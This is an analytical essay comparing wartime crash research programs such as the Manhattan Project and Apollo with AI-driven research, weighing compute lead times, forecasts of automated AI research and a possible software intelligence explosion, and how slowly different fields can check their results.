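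|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead time therefore grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Investors don't know how well the next scale will pay, so they would rather increase spending tenfold and wait for the result than increase it a thousandfold at once. Longer lead times make them wait longer between increases. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster, which the trend at the time put around 2030, would be delayed until about 2035.

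The argument depends on investors waiting. The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't wait. They ordered full-scale plants before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, but they were spending public money in a war. Epoch AI concedes that lead times can shrink. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and a company can apply for permits before it has the funding. Epoch AI also concedes that little evidence exists on how much extra money would shorten lead times, which is the time-cost trade-off that Scherer and Mansfield found hard to measure.

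So far the companies have not slowed in the way Epoch AI predicted. For its 2035 date, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute would keep growing about 2.2-fold a year, apart from the longer lead times. OpenAI's compute spending has since grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI has also moved up its date for Meta's Hyperion site. In 2025 it expected the site in late 2029 or 2030, and it now expects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different stages of the site.

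The argument still looks strong for construction. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, measured by Epoch AI from the first visible land clearing to the first full gigawatt. Its method allows 150 days between finishing a roof and switching on, because racks and networks can't be installed earlier. By comparison, Hanford's first reactor started 13 months after construction began. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The size of the largest site had been doubling every seven months, so this would be a gap of about a year. Epoch AI still expected the largest site to return to that trend by early 2028.

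### What AI has done for research output so far

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The company attributed one model's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

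The facts are unlikely to have changed that much in six weeks. The October statement deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend, whereas the later one was an executive's judgment after a run of new releases, though Google had a reason in October to reassure the public that AI was not yet improving itself. The two statements can both be true if AI speeds up coding and releases while compute still determines how good the models are.

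Measurements outside the laboratories suggest a similar gap between writing code and finishing products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. If the other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, had stayed at their old pace, Amdahl's law would put them at about 64 percent of the work. The true share could be lower, because some of the extra code may have been of little use. In either case, the amount of code written is a poor guide to research output, as the Manhattan Project's payroll is.

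OpenAI's researchers are using AI much more, but there is no matching figure for what they get from it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 estimate that their use of coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, was doubling roughly every month, valued at the prices customers pay. A year at that rate would multiply it about 4,000 times. The rate can't last, because OpenAI's compute has been growing only about fourfold a year. Like the growth in the Manhattan Project's spending in its first months, it probably reflects a small starting point. Researchers would be unlikely to increase their use so fast if the agents were useless, though they don't pay for it themselves.

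Anthropic's filing describes a plan but gives no measurement of this kind. Mowshowitz reads it as making "closing the loop", the company's term for AI that improves AI, the core of its business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company selling shares has reasons to stress both the prospect and the risk.

The best public measure of output across companies is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. The faster rate began with a new training method, well before the recent surge in coding agents, so AI's own help with research can't be the main cause. Over the same period, training compute grew exponentially while the index rose in a straight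 line, which may not mean diminishing returns. Penicillin output could be counted in doses, but a point on the index has no fixed value, so a gain from 160 to 170 could matter far more to users than one from 100 to 110.

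## Arguments over whether the history limits AI-driven research

So far AI research looks a lot like a very large crash program, and it is tempting to conclude that the history also limits what happens when AI systems do much or all of the work of human researchers. The argument goes like this:

1. Crash programs were the fastest expansions of research that any state has achieved.
2. Shortages of people and materials, and the time that testing takes, limited their speed.
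3. AI-driven research will meet the same limits.
4. Therefore AI-driven research will expand no faster than the crash programs did.

Even if the argument's premises are true, its conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two efforts can meet the same kind of limit and still grow at very different speeds. At the rate American universities were training physicists in 1941, the profession would have taken almost fourteen years to double. AI research depends on chips, whose number has been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review of whether AI could speed up its own development. The argument works only if the limits on AI-driven research are about as tight as the wartime ones.

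### Could a larger effort have gone faster?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about half a percent of GDP or less at their peak, and OSRD cost far less than that. A critic can argue that these figures show only what governments tried, and that a government willing to spend 5 percent would have gone faster. If so, the programs set a lower bound on how fast research can go, but no upper bound.

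Levin and Maas give a reason to doubt that more money would always have helped. They think that if the United States had spent 4 or even 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet discovered fission, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

This reply is good for 1932 but weaker after 1941, when planners knew roughly what they needed. More money might have started the uranium plants sooner. It would have done less for radar, because 78 percent of the country's top physicists had worked on OSRD research by October 1941. So the critic is right that the programs could have been faster, though probably not ten times faster.

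The compute in AI companies' largest training runs has grown as fast as OSRD's budget did at first, and has kept up that pace for much longer. This also weakens the claim that crash programs mark the limit on how fast research inputs can grow.

The argument also leaves out political limits. The American government was slow to commit to the bomb, and the draft took scientists the laboratories wanted to keep. Political limits could return for AI as regulation or public opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues think could slow automated research even if the technology works. But such limits depend on what governments decide, so the wartime record is no guide to how tight they will be.

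### Copying researchers instead of training them

The best objection to the upper-bound argument is that AI systems can be copied. A wartime laboratory couldn't wait ten years for a new senior physicist, so it recruited one from elsewhere. An AI developer has to train a system only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so its research is limited by compute rather than by the supply of researchers.

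Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware needed to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. But these copies could do the work of far fewer researchers. If a system had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

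Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a bolder claim in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects developers to be able to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers soon after AI can do the job. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he was writing. He points out that a company could never train and onboard 100 million new employees, but it could onboard one AI system and copy it. The copies would not resign either, so a developer would avoid the constant rehiring that the Manhattan Project's contractors had to do.

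Recent trends give a rough idea of how fast such a workforce could grow after the initial jump. Suppose the number of chips keeps doubling every seven months and better software halves the computing each copy needs every six months, which is about the recent pace by Forethought's estimate. The number of copies the world's chips could run would then double every 1 / (1/7 + 1/6), or about 3.2, months. By comparison, OSRD's budget doubled every 5.3 months in its fastest-growing years, and the number of physicists on war work doubled in about seven and a half months. The AI workforce would also not be limited by a fixed pool of trained people, though it would still need chip factories, memory and power.

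Copies of an AI system all have the same blind spots, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. This was less of a problem for a wartime laboratory. Parallel approaches that share a flaw have the same problem. A developer could run several different systems, but it would have to train each of them.

### Experiments become the scarce input

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Copies of an AI system doing this research would add no computing power and would use some of it to run. Aschenbrenner calls limited computing power the most important bottleneck. He therefore expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress in algorithms only about tenfold, though that would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

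He expects even a tenfold gain because he thinks better researchers waste less compute. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that most projects could use three to ten times less compute by avoiding bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments. Small experiments can also be enough. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days.

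He also reports a good counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they add little to progress at the leading laboratories. If the laboratories were short of research labor, you would expect the academics to matter more. But the academics lack the laboratories' code and unpublished results as well as their compute, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain their small contribution.

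In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) hold training compute constant and first consider an AI system that matches the best human coders but is much faster and cheaper. They suppose it makes coding about 100 times as fast and guess that research as a whole then becomes about five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments, analyse the results and decide what to do next. Most of that gain comes from using the same compute better. For example, a laboratory can put all of its chips on its most important project because the code for the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends.

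Next they consider a system that can do the whole job of the best human researchers, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many workers. They build up the estimate in steps:

- Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own thinking. From small surveys, the forecast assumes that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40 percent of their normal pace, and that those with a thirtieth would work at 22 percent. Thirty times 0.22 is about 7.
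- Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by about 3, since the extra workers can watch experiments as they run and plan each one more carefully.
- Making every worker as good as the best one multiplies it by about 2.5.
- The copies' lack of variety takes some of the gain away, leaving a speed-up of about 26, which they round to 25.

The 40 percent figure is one of the weakest parts of the calculation. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 60 percent, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they thought researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute. A separate list of possible gains gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. They have since published a revised model.

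Davidson and Houlden (2025), in another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also suppose that 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed replace each researcher, but that each copy is only as capable as that researcher. The paper's median estimate of the initial speed-up is a factor of 8, within a range of 2 to 32.

The table compares the three forecasts. Its last column gives the value of λ, the exponent relating research effort to output, at which each forecast's increase in labor would produce its speed-up.

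| Forecast | Increase in research labor | Speed-up of software progress | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1,000,000 times | 10 times | 0.17 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 900 times | 8 times | 0.31 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 900 times, of higher ability | 25 times | 0.47 |

Wartime physics was consistent with a λ anywhere from 0.17 to 0.63, so none of these forecasters assumes that extra researchers help more than they may have in 1942. They expect faster progress because they expect a far larger increase in research labor. Their forecasts already include the diminishing returns from extra staff that a historian might raise as an objection.

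### A hundred times the labor and three times the experiments

The forecasts differ partly because nobody knows how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of labor can make up for a shortage of compute by designing its experiments better. If σ is below 1, extra labor soon becomes nearly useless without extra experiments. The usual formula is

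F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is total research effort, K is experiments, L is labor, and γ is the weight on experiments. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, so γ is 0.5, and then labor rises 100-fold while experiments rise 3-fold.

If labor substitutes easily for experiments, with σ = 2.58, then ρ is 0.61. Raising the inputs to this power gives 1.96 for experiments and 16.8 for labor. Their average is 9.4, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives an effort about 39 times as large.

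If substitution is hard, with σ = 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes a harmonic mean, 1 / (0.5/3 + 0.5/100), which is about 5.8. Doubling the labor again would raise this only to about 5.9.

| How well labor replaces experiments | σ | Research effort after the increase | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2.58 | 39 times | no limit |
| Moderately | 1 | 17 times | no limit |
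| With difficulty | 0.5 | 5.8 times | 6 times |
| Not at all | 0 | 3 times | 3 times |

How much the increase in effort speeds up progress depends on λ. If λ is 0.6, for example, 39 times the effort would make progress 9 times as fast, and 5.8 times the effort would make it 2.9 times as fast.

The estimates at the two ends of the table come from the same study. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the staff, wages and compute of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they measured experiments by the amount of compute, σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee, as you would expect if compute can replace labor.

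They then measured experiments by the number of near-frontier training runs a company could afford. Leading models had grown so much that the price of each run had risen faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This time they estimated σ at about zero, which means labor can't replace such experiments. In this version of the model, tripling a company's research compute achieves nothing if its largest training runs also triple in size, because the company can still afford only the same number of frontier experiments.

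I don't think either estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that share changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on frontier experiments. Davidson and Houlden use σ = 1, roughly the middle of the disputed range, and acknowledge that this assumption is important.

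### Would the speed-up keep growing?

A tenfold speed-up might lead to a larger one. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware. The idea is that better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Nothing like this was possible in wartime, because better radar didn't produce more physicists.

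Forethought illustrates the condition for an explosion with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress then keeps accelerating and in principle becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then.

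Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy example, r is 0.63 in the case where progress slows and 1.7 in the case where it accelerates.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, barely above the threshold. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software and raise it to 4 because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They then lower it to 1.2 because compute would no longer be growing and the easiest improvements would run out. Without the increase to 4, the same reductions would have given about 0.4, and progress would have slowed. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends on two upward adjustments that nobody can measure well, and Davidson and Houlden's own range for r runs from 0.4 to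 3.6. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

These odds assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems are doing, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. They also assume that compute stays fixed, which probably makes them too low.

Training a new model is a serial step, and for the largest models it takes months. Forethought thinks this would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. If better software made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the next model ten times larger and still finish training in a third of the time. Hanford's engineers could not shorten their wait this way, because research could not make the irradiated slugs cool faster.

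The most recent attempt to measure the feedback suggests it is still too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising, so their estimate is weak evidence about 2027.

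They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until the other parts limit further gains. If two parts each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to every field of research. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A parameter θ (theta) measures how much the weakest tasks hold back the others. At θ = 1 the tasks add up. At θ = −1 progress follows the harmonic mean, as in the example with σ = 0.5, and the slowest tasks dominate. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific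 and technological fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field, though the study covered variation among people, not among machines.

Roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labor. If AI made that entire third infinitely productive, research would speed up only 2.25 times at θ = −1. This is the product of two factors of 1.5, one from no longer waiting for the non-labor tasks and the other from spending their share of the budget on the tasks that people still do. If AI could take over only half of the non-labor tasks, because the rest involve buildings, materials and instruments, research would speed up 1.44 times.

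Taking over people's tasks matters much more. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the tasks people now do would speed research up by at most 4 times, and automating 90 percent by at most 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires automating slightly more than half of those tasks.

A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet his field, economics, hasn't sped up nearly as much. Similarly, the AI copies that Aschenbrenner imagines would speed up research only modestly if they could write code but not choose the right experiments.

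A simple calculation like this keeps the share of tasks left to people fixed, but that share may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by having each advance in AI reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. However, the paper leaves out experiment compute, the scarce resource that matters most in the other forecasts.

### The runway

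Levin and Maas judge whether a crash program is likely to work by the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. The atomic bomb had almost none before 1939, but by 1942 planners could assign uranium enrichment, metallurgy and explosives to different teams. Levin and Maas call the period after this point a "runway", when a very large increase in money and people could bring success within several years.

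They asked whether AI had reached the runway toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. In 2020 they thought it most likely had not, largely because of how companies were spending their money. No AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion and would presumably have invested more if anyone had shown them a convincing plan. They also thought private companies could not afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

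By this test AI has now reached the runway, since private companies are investing a larger share of GDP in AI data centers than the Manhattan Project took. But investors can be wrong about whether a field is ready. Levin and Maas point out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a similar goal between 1983 and 1993, when the field was nowhere near ready.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast contains a more direct estimate, although it dates from April 2025. They gave a 30 percent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem that extra engineers could do little to solve. They gave a 55 percent chance that it would mainly take new training environments, and a 15 percent chance that there would be no gap. By their estimates, AI research probably already had the science it needed for that step, but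 might not have.

I think the answer differs between parts of AI research. Money can buy larger training runs, which have brought fairly predictable gains for years. Teaching an AI system to judge which experiments are worth running looks more like the chemists' problem with synthetic penicillin, because nobody can tell in advance how many steps remain.

### How researchers check their results

Even a very able AI researcher has to test its ideas, and how long that takes depends on the field. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are easy to test. The times in the table are rough.

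| Kind of research | What checks a result | Time for one check | What extra AI labor can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked mathematics | A proof checker | Minutes to hours | Very little |
| Software | Automated tests, then real use | Minutes for tests, months for use | Waiting for users to find the faults |
| Laboratory biology | Experiments on molecules, cells or animals | Days to months | Growth, reactions and laboratory capacity |
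| New drugs | Trials in patients | Years | Waiting to see what happens to the patients |

Research in mathematics can go fast because it involves almost no waiting. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. According to the company's account, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, its AI system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Scott Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

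*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by Mowshowitz, describes another success, a set of proofs that OpenAI's model also put into a form that Lean could check. Failed runs attract less attention, so three days is probably shorter than a typical attempt on a problem of this difficulty. But none of the wartime limits seriously applied to these projects, which needed no new physicists, factory or test flight. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but this is usually much quicker than finding the proof.

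In software, an AI system can run thousands of tests in an hour and correct its code after each one, but tests catch only the faults somebody thought to look for. The fuel lines on the second Saturn V passed their ground tests and then broke in flight. AI research lies somewhere between software and laboratory science. Engineers can immediately measure whether a change makes a program run faster on a chip, but they may need a large training run to find out whether a new model design is better. The changes that are easy to check also have less room for gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using a chip at 50 percent efficiency can only get twice as fast.

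Laboratory biology has steps that must be done in sequence, because cells take time to grow and each round's result determines what to try next. Ding (2026) argues in *Scaling Science* that as AI makes it faster to think of hypotheses, the bottleneck moves to testing them physically. Computer predictions can replace some of these tests, but not reliably. A protein design study that Ding cites found that many candidates that had passed screening by a leading prediction program failed in the laboratory.

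Laboratories can make many measurements at once, however. One team that Ding describes produced about 776,000 measurements of protein stability, and another project collected chemical measurements on some two million RNA sequences. Biology can therefore use more AI labor than its dependence on experiments suggests, provided somebody builds the laboratories. Most of the gain would come from testing more ideas in each round, since each round would take about as long as before.

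Drug trials leave the least room for AI to speed up research. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of them are trials in patients, AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.7 times as fast. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after three years takes at least three years, however many doctors or AI systems work on it. Recruiting patients at more hospitals shortens only the time before the last patient starts.

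AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. Fewer trials would fail, so the same number would yield more useful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. AI could also look for drugs with effects so large and quick that a small trial is enough. Penicillin was such a drug, but most new drugs are not. Regulators could accept shorter trials, much as NASA accepted fewer test flights before Apollo 8, but patients would then bear more risk, as the astronauts did.
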